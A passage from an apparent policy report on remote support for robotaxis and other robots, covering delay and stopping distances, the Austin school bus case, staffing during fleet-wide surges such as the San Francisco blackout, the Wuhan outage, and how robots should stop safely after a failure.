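| 10 mph | 1.7 m | 6.7 m | 1.7 m | 10.1 m |
| 30 mph | 5.1 m | 20.1 m | 15.0 m | 40.2 m |

The person's reaction uses up far more road than the network does. At 10 mph, halving the delay would shorten the stop by less than a metre, while halving the speed would shorten it by more than five. (Delay does further harm to steering, because the driver keeps correcting for a position that the car has already left.)

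A company can also use this calculation to set a speed cap. If *D* is the clear distance ahead, *T* the delay plus reaction time and *a* the braking rate, the highest safe speed *v* satisfies *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *D*. With the values above, the highest safe speed is 2.3 mph for 2 clear metres, 5.4 mph for 5 metres and 9.9 mph for 10 metres, or roughly 1 mph per clear metre over this range. A fixed cap of 10 mph is therefore too high beside a fence or in a narrow dead end, where remote drivers are most likely to be needed.

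The same arithmetic applies to a robot's arm. Even at 0.25 metres per second, a hand moves 47 centimetres before a remote operator's correction reaches it. The operator can't be relied on to keep the hand from hitting someone, so the robot needs its own force limit and an interlock that stops the arm on contact.

### Why the 300-millisecond threshold applies to driving

Markey's office writes that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing 2019 research led by Stefan Neumeier. But *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) lists 250 milliseconds as the maximum delay and, based on a user study, describes 300 as "tolerable." The 300-millisecond figure is better treated as roughly where remote driving becomes difficult than as a line between safe and unsafe.

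The delay threshold also depends on the rest of the equipment. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) tested 25 people in a driving simulator, combining two levels of added delay, 100 and 300 milliseconds, with two levels of video quality. A weak mobile connection is likely to both delay and blur the picture, so a company that wants its own threshold could copy that design with its own screens, vehicles and staff.

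Remote assistance doesn't have a comparable threshold. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles through road works, argues that delay matters less in assistance because the vehicle keeps control of its speed and brakes. If an exchange takes five seconds, moving the agent from Arizona to the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds, or 4%.

The safety of assistance depends on how old the agent's picture is when the car acts on the answer. In five seconds, a pedestrian can walk 7 metres, and a parked bus can start loading children. Each answer should therefore include the time of the picture it was based on, and the car should discard the answer if the picture is too old or the scene has changed. Markey's office acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has established how long a delay is dangerous for assistance, so a company has to justify the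 age limit it sets with its own tests.

### The Austin school bus

The Austin case shows how a wrong answer can get through even when there is no emergency and no remote person is steering. The sequence of events comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

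At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The weather was clear, and no divider separated the two directions of traffic. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

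The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

These findings are preliminary. NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released them in March 2026, and the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). NTSB does not say why the agent answered "No" or what the agent's screen showed, so its account is better evidence about the design of the exchange than about the agent.

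The question was badly designed. It combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either was false or that the agent couldn't see any signals. It directed the agent to the software's guess instead of asking what was happening in the road, and it didn't mention that "No" would let the car go. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless cars that stop and need help, argues that developers must formalise remote guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it without ambiguity. A better prompt would ask about the bus and the lights separately, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and state what the car will do after each reply.

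The agent may also have lacked context. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a single picture can show an active signal as off. A clip of several seconds would show the light flashing, and a close-up would show the stop arms. But more video could also mislead, because four human drivers had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, and an agent who saw them might have concluded that the bus wasn't loading. The prompt should therefore show the bus at full resolution and not rely on the agent's impression of the traffic.

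The most serious fault is that the software let one word from a person override the car's correct decision to stop. A check for obstacles would not have helped, since the lane was clear and the danger was a child who might step into it. Under a safer rule, the car would obey "stop" or "wait" at once, but would act on an answer that lifts a restriction only if something else supported it, such as the car's own view of the stop arms folding in.

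Suppose a fleet's cars send remote agents 1,000 questions a day about school buses that are loading, and the agents wrongly answer "No" to 1% of them. If that answer alone lets the car proceed, ten cars a day pass a loading bus. If the car must also detect that the bus's signals have stopped, and wrongly does so in 5% of cases, the number falls to one every two days. This assumes the two errors are independent, which is optimistic because glare that causes a software error can also obscure the agent's view. The rule makes cars wait longer, but the law already requires them to wait for a loading school bus.

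Waymo recalled its cars' software over school bus safety in December 2025, and NHTSA is now examining whether that fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Where remote staff work and which licence they hold

About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines, and none of the other six companies uses overseas staff. Markey's office objects that distance adds delay, that foreign law may govern data security, and that a Philippine driving licence is no substitute for an American one. It also asks whether the agent in the Austin case held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information.

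McNamara defends the arrangement in the Waymo letter. Overseas agents must hold a valid Philippine licence, have a clean driving record, pass drug tests and have upper-intermediate English (B2 on the European scale). Waymo trains them on local American road rules and retrains them every six months. Only a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. For example, the NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. McNamara also argues that delay depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance, and points out that Waymo's two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart.

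The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against overseas staff, and it doesn't show that they are equally accurate either. The senator's office is right that using them adds delay, but the delay is slight. The senator's point about foreign law is stronger, because training cannot change which country's authorities can demand access from a contractor.

A driving licence is weak evidence that someone can do remote guidance. Recognising a flashing light on a bus doesn't require one, and a Michigan licence doesn't show knowledge of Texas law. Motional employs a few agents who could not get a licence because of a physical disability, but such a disability need not stop someone from understanding a traffic scene. A licence does give employers a driving record to check, which is why Aurora says it requires one. Licences are much more relevant to remote driving,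 because remote drivers need ordinary driving skills and must also learn to drive without the feel of the car. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city require licences for all remote operators, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

Error rates would be better evidence. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into every agent's normal work, at every centre, and compare the results by type of question. This would reveal any gap between Arizona and Manila, and any question that agents everywhere get wrong.

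### Training, fatigue and attention

The companies already train their staff. Motional's programme takes about 60 days. May Mobility moves its trainees from simulation to private roads and then to supervised work on public roads. Waymo tests its agents on playback of real events.

Waymo measures remote agents' correctness and handling time, and Motional measures successful completion and how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Measuring time is reasonable when a car is blocking traffic, but it rewards quick answers, and an agent who needs ten more seconds to look at a bus should not be scored lower for taking them. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. This removes a risk quickly but may make staff reluctant to report near-misses, so an answer of "can't tell" should never count as an error.

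An operator examination could use two measures from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). The experimenters planted failures in a simulated tracked robot's journey, then recorded how close to each failure the operator intervened and whether the operator's waypoint helped the robot recover. Unlike a multiple-choice test on road rules, both measures show how the operator's actions affect the robot.

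Shift lengths vary by company. Aurora's specialists work 12 hours. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Answering occasional questions for a long shift might be easier than driving constantly for a short one, so shift length alone doesn't show who is more tired. An assessor should ask for data on accuracy in each hour of a shift and move the breaks to just before accuracy starts to fall.

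Better displays can help too. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual and touch warnings for staff monitoring automated ground and air vehicles. Touch warnings, alone or with visual ones, improved awareness without adding workload, but the study measured both awareness and workload by questionnaire. People who feel more aware may not answer more accurately, so a company should test the warnings on planted scenes before relying on them.

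### Permitted actions, speed caps and checks

Every form of remote help should depend on the robot's ability to stop safely by itself. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) bases the limits of remote operation on that ability, and warns that a situation the software cannot manage could create an unreasonable risk. Remote driving also needs its own approved operating conditions. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of safety drivers who intervened during remote driving, argues that these conditions must reflect the limits of the remote driver as well as the system. For example, a car that can drive itself on a rainy night may be unsafe to drive remotely if water on the camera blurs the driver's view.

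The caps below are starting points based on the distance calculation and the limits that Waymo and Tesla have set. A company that wants a higher cap should show test results that support it.

| Permitted action | Speed cap | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | None added; the robot waits or drives itself | One fact per question, with "can't tell" available; answer still fresh; independent support before the robot lifts a restriction |
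| Draw or approve a path | The software's normal limit for that place | Obstacles, road edge and traffic rules, checked again throughout the movement |
| Move a stopped vehicle slowly | 2 mph, for a short distance per command | Standing start; live view of the ground all round; nobody under or beside the vehicle; automatic braking on |
| Drive a vehicle | 1 mph per clear metre, and never above 10 mph | Standing start; licensed and specially trained driver; measured delay within the tested limit; automatic braking on; automatic stop if the link fails |
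| Move a home robot's arm | 0.25 m per second near people | Force limit and contact stop on the robot; anyone in the room can stop it |
| Move a robot mower | Walking pace or slower | Blade off, with an interlock that no remote command can override |

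## Staffing remote support for a fleet-wide emergency

Clear prompts and speed caps help only if someone answers the robot's request. A robot that asks for guidance often stands still until it gets an answer, so when a support centre falls behind, stopped robots build up in the street. Team size therefore affects safety, and a company can calculate in advance how many people it needs.

### Sizing a team for an ordinary day

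The *load* is the average number of agents who are busy at once. It equals the *request rate*, the number of requests the whole fleet sends per hour, multiplied by the *handling time*, how long an agent spends on each request. If 1,000 robots each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the load is 1,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 8.3 agents.

Nine agents could just keep up, but requests arrive unevenly, so some would wait. Telephone engineers use the Erlang C formula to find how many. With load *a* and *c* agents, the chance that a request has to wait is

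*C* = *T* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *T*), where *T* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*).

The mean wait is *C* times the handling time, divided by (*c* − *a*). The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary around their average.

| Agents on duty | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 9 seconds |
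| 12 | 18% | 1.4 seconds |
| 14 | 5% | 0.3 seconds |

A manager might reasonably question whether the company needs all twelve agents, since they are idle for almost a third of their shift.

### When requests rise tenfold

Suppose a blackout makes each robot request help ten times an hour. Handling those requests would keep 83 agents fully occupied. Erlang C no longer applies at this load because it would predict a queue that grows without limit. The real queue cannot grow larger than the fleet, since a robot that is already waiting sends no new requests.

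Each robot alternates between moving for a time *Z* and standing still for a time *R* while it waits for an agent and the agent handles its request. If *N* robots share a team that answers *X* requests per second, then *N* = *X*(*R* + *Z*), so *R* = *N*/*X* − *Z*. Twelve agents who each take 30 seconds per request answer 0.4 requests per second, and each robot moves for 360 seconds between requests. For 1,000 robots, *R* = 1,000/0.4 − 360 = 2,140 seconds, or about 36 minutes. The number of robots standing still is *XR* = 0.4 × 2,140 = 856.

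At that request rate, 12 agents can keep only 144 robots moving, however large the fleet is, so each robot added to the area increases the number standing still by one.

The collapse is also fast. If the whole fleet is moving when the surge begins, half of it is at a standstill in a little over five minutes. After requests return to normal, the same team needs just over an hour to clear the backlog. Surges much smaller than tenfold can also overwhelm the team, which reaches its limit at about 1.5 times the ordinary rate. At twice the ordinary rate, 280 robots stand still.

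The ratio of robots to staff is 83 to 1 on both days, so it doesn't show the difference between them. Monthly averages barely show it either. In a 30-day month with one five-hour surge, the agents would answer roughly 722,000 requests instead of 720,000, and the mean wait over the month would still be under half a minute. An overseer should ask for the longest wait and the largest number of robots stopped at the same time.

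Requests that arrive together cause long waits even when the hourly total is normal. If 200 robots ask for help at the same moment and all 12 agents are free, the last answer comes after more than eight minutes. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) develops a staffing method for such batches. It models a system in which a car sends many possible versions of the next few seconds to several people at once, and it sets the team size by the probability that a batch will exceed the team's capacity. Blackouts produce batches for a different reason, but the probability of exceeding capacity is still a better staffing target than the average wait.

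### How many robots one person can supervise

Published estimates of how many machines one person can support remotely differ by a factor of thousands. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), which simulates people driving trucks remotely, is at the low end. Its losses grow steeply with fewer than 0.6 operators per truck (more than about 1.7 trucks per person). But the gain is larger at 0.5 operators per truck than at 0.6 (47% against 40%), which suggests that the cheapest team for a company may be one small enough to cause some delays.

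*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by the researcher Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request. At those rates, one operator handling requests back to back could support more than 4,700 moving cars.

The weak point is the 397-hour figure, which is the average time between disengagements from automated driving for Waymo's test cars in California in 2018. A car can ask for advice many times without disengaging, and the average reflects ordinary days rather than a fleet-wide emergency.

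Both results follow from how often a robot needs a person and for how long. With handling time *s*, one agent can support at most (*Z* + *s*)/*s* robots, which in the example above is 121 on an ordinary day and 13 in the surge. Daw and colleagues found remote centres substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. That would hold even at 13 robots per agent, but it doesn't justify staffing for 121 robots per agent.

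### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported, in response to questions from the state's Public Utilities Commission, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Traffic lights began to fail at about noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for hours the company saw no notable problems. But a car may also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for the reply. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

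The city had trouble much earlier, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in. An ambulance that set out for Natoma and 7th Streets at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car blocked a fire unit even though the city had twice messaged self-driving companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was on hold ten minutes later.

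Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers are much higher because staff were too busy to file reports. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, so ending the rides did not quickly clear the streets.

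Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority. SFCTA's summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. The stops involved 829 cars, some of which stopped more than once. Waymo's count also includes delays from ordinary congestion and retrievals of cars parked out of traffic, so it doesn't measure obstruction alone.

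### Waymo's explanation and the March hearing

Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. It blamed the delays on a spike in confirmation requests, made under a rule from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages.

The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the work would have totalled 58 hours. Waymo reported having 70 agents on duty two months later, and that many could have finished the checks in 50 minutes. Perhaps the checks took far longer, cars sent repeated requests, or only some agents could handle them while the rest helped cars in other cities.

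Before Waymo published its account, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested other causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: lost mobile signal, cars that rejected every suggestion, and a poor system for sorting and reassigning requests. Such a system can make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. A minute-by-minute log of requests, replies and rejections would show which of these causes mattered.

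San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency department, complained to them about the hold times and said her responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In a similar failure on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor, according to SFMTA.

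Waymo apologised and accepted that moving its cars was not the responders' job. But according to SFCTA, it declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would have more capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January the company had also withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo released that number three weeks later.

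A sudden rise in dark-signal requests now triggers an internal alert at Waymo, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to ask about dark signals, product director Chinmay Jain said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described a triage system and more training for hotline staff, and promised a line that stays open during large events.

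Most of the software changes address dark signals, but later jams had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, and that crews towed several that had run out of battery. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after cars got stuck on flooded streets.

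### Remedies and their costs

The worked example shows how much each change to the support system would achieve in a tenfold surge.

| Change | Robots standing still | Time each stands still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 856 | 36 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 712 | 15 minutes |
| Half the handling time | 712 | 15 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 712 | 30 minutes |
| Half the fleet withdrawn beforehand | 356 | 15 minutes |
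| Twice the agents, half the handling time and half the requests | about 20 | under 20 seconds |

Doubling the staff without changing anything else helps less than one might expect, because every robot that gets moving soon needs help again. To prevent a lasting queue through staffing alone, the company would need at least 77 agents instead of 12, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could train office staff to help in emergencies, but they would need regular practice, and if they took five minutes to log in, half the fleet would have stopped before they could answer a request.

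Reducing requests costs much less and takes effect immediately, but the car loses a second opinion, possibly in the places where driving is hardest. Police directed traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions during the blackout, and Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 partly over their handling of manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A blackout setting should therefore still let a car request help when it detects a person directing traffic.

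Triage lets agents answer the most urgent requests first, though it doesn't increase the number they can answer per minute. If 5% of the 856 robots are blocking an ambulance route or a junction, 12 agents who start with those 43 can answer them all in under two minutes. To identify these robots, the fleet server needs live information from the city as well as each robot's position.

The order matters again when robots block one another. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if the system treats each car separately. Answering a boxed-in car wastes the agent's time, and the car may have to request help again. One person should handle the whole junction and release the cars in sequence. That person will be away from the general queue for several minutes but may free a dozen cars.

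Safety researcher Philip Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo waited because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That justifies continuing trips in progress, particularly when trains and trams have also cut their service, but not accepting new ones. A company can stop new bookings first and park its empty cars while occupied ones finish their trips. The empty cars should park nearby if they can, since a car that crosses ten dark junctions to reach a depot may send ten more requests. Waymo's own facilities had also lost power by about 3 p.m. Suspending bookings early means losing fares and stranding customers, including after false alarms.

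Some cars will still need a person on site. If ten crews each took half an hour per car, 63 retrievals would take more than three hours, and crews have to travel through the same gridlock. Waymo discussed using companies such as DoorDash for ad hoc help. This could add people quickly, but they would need training and authority to move a car. The need for crews will grow with vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that police and firefighters can't move such vehicles without towing them.

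A separate line for emergency services is the cheapest remedy. The 31 calls came over about five hours, or roughly six an hour. If each took five minutes, three dedicated people would leave only about 2% of callers waiting. Real calls would cluster, so a company might want five people. They must also be able to put a blocked ambulance ahead of every other request, or the car will still be slow to move even when the call is answered quickly.

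### A stress test before the fleet grows

In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, as in the San Francisco blackout, but the staff ruled the objection outside their review. A written procedure can't show whether enough people will answer, so an overseer should test the procedure. SFMTA has asked for tabletop and on-road exercises that scale with fleet size, and Koopman has proposed mock disasters at Waymo's test sites, with city officials taking part.

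To test whether remote support could handle a fleet-wide emergency, the company would supply the request log from its worst day. The overseer would scale that log to the size of the proposed fleet, or multiply normal requests by ten if the company had never had a surge. Simulated robots would then send recorded scenes to the real support centre. The test should start without warning on an evening shift. Agents would keep serving real robots, with extra staff standing by to protect those robots. Halfway through, the test would simulate the loss of the largest centre. City dispatchers would call the emergency line at the same time. On a closed course, crews would clear a junction full of robots that block one another.

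The 30-second limit below is the legal requirement that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited at the hearing. The other pass marks are starting points.

| What the overseer measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time until the surge triggers an alarm | 1 minute |
| Time until new trips stop and empty robots start to park | 2 minutes |
| Robots stuck in traffic for more than 2 minutes | At most 1 in 100 at any time |
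| Time to answer each emergency call | 30 seconds |
| Time to move a robot that blocks an emergency vehicle | 2 minutes from the call |
| Time for crews to clear every robot that can't move | 1 hour |

The measured handling time and request rate then give a limit on fleet size. A team of *c* agents can support at most *c*(*Z* + *s*)/*s* robots without a lasting queue, which is 156 for the 12 agents in the example. A company that wants 1,000 robots in the same area would have to add agents, reduce requests, or show that it can park the other 844 before they block the road. It should repeat the test before each large expansion and after any software update that increases the request rate.

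## Making robots stop safely when a link, server or motor fails

When a mobile link drops or a server crashes, remote staff can't reach the affected robots, so the robots have to get themselves to safety. The developer therefore has to work out in advance how a robot should respond to each fault in each kind of place.

### Specifying a stop

To be usable as a specification, "stop if the connection fails" must be expanded to cover how the robot detects the fault, what it does next, when that action is the safer choice, what it does when it isn't, and what must happen before the robot moves again.

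A lost link is the mildest failure, because the robot's sensors, software and motors still work. The robot detects it when regular messages from the server stop. Short gaps are normal in tunnels, so a car might continue as usual for ten seconds, stop accepting new passengers after a minute, and then finish its trip and park. A single car can't tell a server failure from a lost link, but a server failure makes the whole fleet look for parking at once. Each car should therefore store its own list of places to park.

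Stale data is harder to detect because messages keep arriving. For example, a robot may still be following this morning's road closures. The age limit on remote answers should therefore apply to every message from the server.

Sensor and motor faults also limit which manoeuvres a robot can still make. A car that loses one of several cameras can probably still drive slowly to the kerb. If it loses all view of the road, stopping where it is will usually be safer than steering blind.

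| Choice | Safer when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The gap is short and the robot needs nothing from the link | The next step depends on a remote answer |
| Finish the task, then take no more | The robot senses, steers and brakes normally | The fault could get worse on the way |
| Pull aside | It can still see and steer, and there is space nearby | It would have to cross fast traffic with damaged sensors |
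| Stop in place | It can't see or steer, or someone is in its path | It is on a fast road, a junction or a level crossing |
| Sit or lie down | A legged robot has the power and control to lower itself | It is on stairs, or someone is close beside it |

The preferred response to a failure depends on the machine. A delivery cart halfway across a road should finish crossing, while a mower can stop its blade and stay where it is. No remote command should be able to re-arm the mower after an emergency stop.

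### Zero speed in a live traffic lane

*When Stopping Fails* points out that the usual approach to minimal risk conditions assumes that less motion means less risk. That is true of collisions the car would cause itself, but it ignores the risk that drivers behind will hit the stopped car. Suppose a driver is following a van at 80 km/h when the van changes lanes, revealing a stopped robotaxi 50 metres ahead. Even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, the driver hits the robotaxi at about 62 km/h.

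*Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles leave a minimal risk condition, considers a stop in a motorway lane usually unsafe, even when the car has no better option. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, so there should be a strong incentive to get a car stopped in the lane back into traffic or onto the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous on slower streets. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* says that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings can't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well.

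A stopped car's risk of being hit also grows with time. Suppose a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the stopped car. Over two hours, the chance of a collision is 21%. If the car crawls to a lay-by 200 metres away at 20 km/h, it spends 36 seconds in the lane and about 12 vehicles come up behind it. Even if each were ten times as likely to hit the crawling car, the risk would be only 1.2%. With these invented but plausible figures, waiting in the lane is safer only if help arrives within about six minutes.

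An operator's reports may not reveal this difference. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft UN regulation for automated driving, noted that the draft did not require a company to report a stop that achieved the required condition in an unsafe location. The draft also did not define an unsafe location. The UN forum adopted the regulation that June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Whatever the final reporting rule requires, an assessor should ask for records of every stop, sorted by location and duration, and should not count a stop in a live lane as a minimal risk condition merely because the car is stationary.

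### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On a Tuesday evening, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers out along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said the outage had affected at least 100 cars. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 80 to 100 cars were affected and that cars stopped on the second and third ring roads.

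One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the app still showed the trip as active and that nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic beside him. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

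Another passenger saw a message on his screen that the driving system was abnormal, that he should keep his seat belt on and that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, according to a Red Star News interview relayed in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). He pressed the SOS button, reached a person within seconds and got out. The system cut off a third passenger's SOS calls, and he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

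Police reported no injuries. Wang mentions online videos of robotaxis that other cars had hit from behind. Smy (2026), in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, cites a count of at least three road accidents linked to the outage. Neither gives details of the individual crashes.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and China paused new robotaxi permits until July. In August, passengers could again book cars in some outer districts. By late November, the company was road-testing in one development zone to prepare for a phased commercial return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

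### The missing cause

The police attributed the outage to a suspected "system failure", which does not identify the cause. FintecDaily reports that a city transport official promised on 2 April to publish the findings of an investigation. By 5 September, Apollo Go had disclosed neither the cause nor its fixes, and there is no sign that the city has since published its findings.

凤凰网 states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with the cloud platform. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. His guess is reasonable, but a bad update or an expired certificate can also stop identical cars together, so the cloud failure remains unconfirmed.

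A few details narrow the possibilities. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, which suggests that it could still move and steer, and that it had stopped in the lane because it was designed to. The passenger who got through on the SOS line had at least some mobile connection. Apollo Go had around 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so the count includes only about one in ten. The rest may have been parked, connected to another server or running another software version.

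Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the mobile network failed, other operators need a second carrier. If a server failed, they need separate regional servers. A bad update calls for slower releases, and an oversensitive self-check may need a new threshold. Without knowing the cause, other companies must guess or pay for all four repairs, and outsiders can't tell whether Apollo Go has fixed the right problem. Knowing the cause matters more because, according to Smy, a similar stoppage in late 2024 also led to a suspension.

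The Next Web (2026) contrasted Wuhan with Waymo, whose remote staff it thought would make being trapped only an inconvenience. The San Francisco backlog is one reason to doubt that, and a failed link would cut off remote staff too. A car that can pull over by itself is the more reliable remedy, and Zhu also recommends it. China's mandatory standard takes effect in July 2027, and 凤凰网 reports that the standard's June draft required cars to handle lost communication locally.

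### When cutting the power is dangerous

A car that loses power can at least hold itself still with its brakes. Some other robots need power to stay safe, which complicates the emergency stop. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Category | What happens | Effect on a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | It falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under power, then power goes off | It can sit or lie down first |
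| 2 | The machine stops and power stays on | It stands still, with its motors still balancing it |

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. Category 0 suits a saw, but it could make a humanoid fall over. A 1.7-metre humanoid that toppled like a rigid pole would reach the floor in little more than a second, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second, though a real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land less hard. Category 1 is usually better for a humanoid, provided that its legs still work and its battery can power the last few seconds of movement. A separate power reserve would let it sit down if the main battery failed.

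A robot's arm must release at once if it has trapped a person against a wall, but its legs must keep working so that the robot doesn't collapse on someone kneeling beside it. One stop button can do both if the arm yields immediately and the legs lower the body before losing power. If the arm carries things, brakes should clamp its joints when power fails, and its gripper should hold the load without power. A suction gripper can't do this, because it drops the load when its pump stops and the vacuum leaks away.

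A flying drone cannot safely use a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. If it loses power at 30 metres, it hits the ground at roughly 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. After losing its link, a drone should fly to a stored landing site, so it needs to keep enough battery in reserve to get there. After a motor fault, it may have to land on the nearest clear ground.

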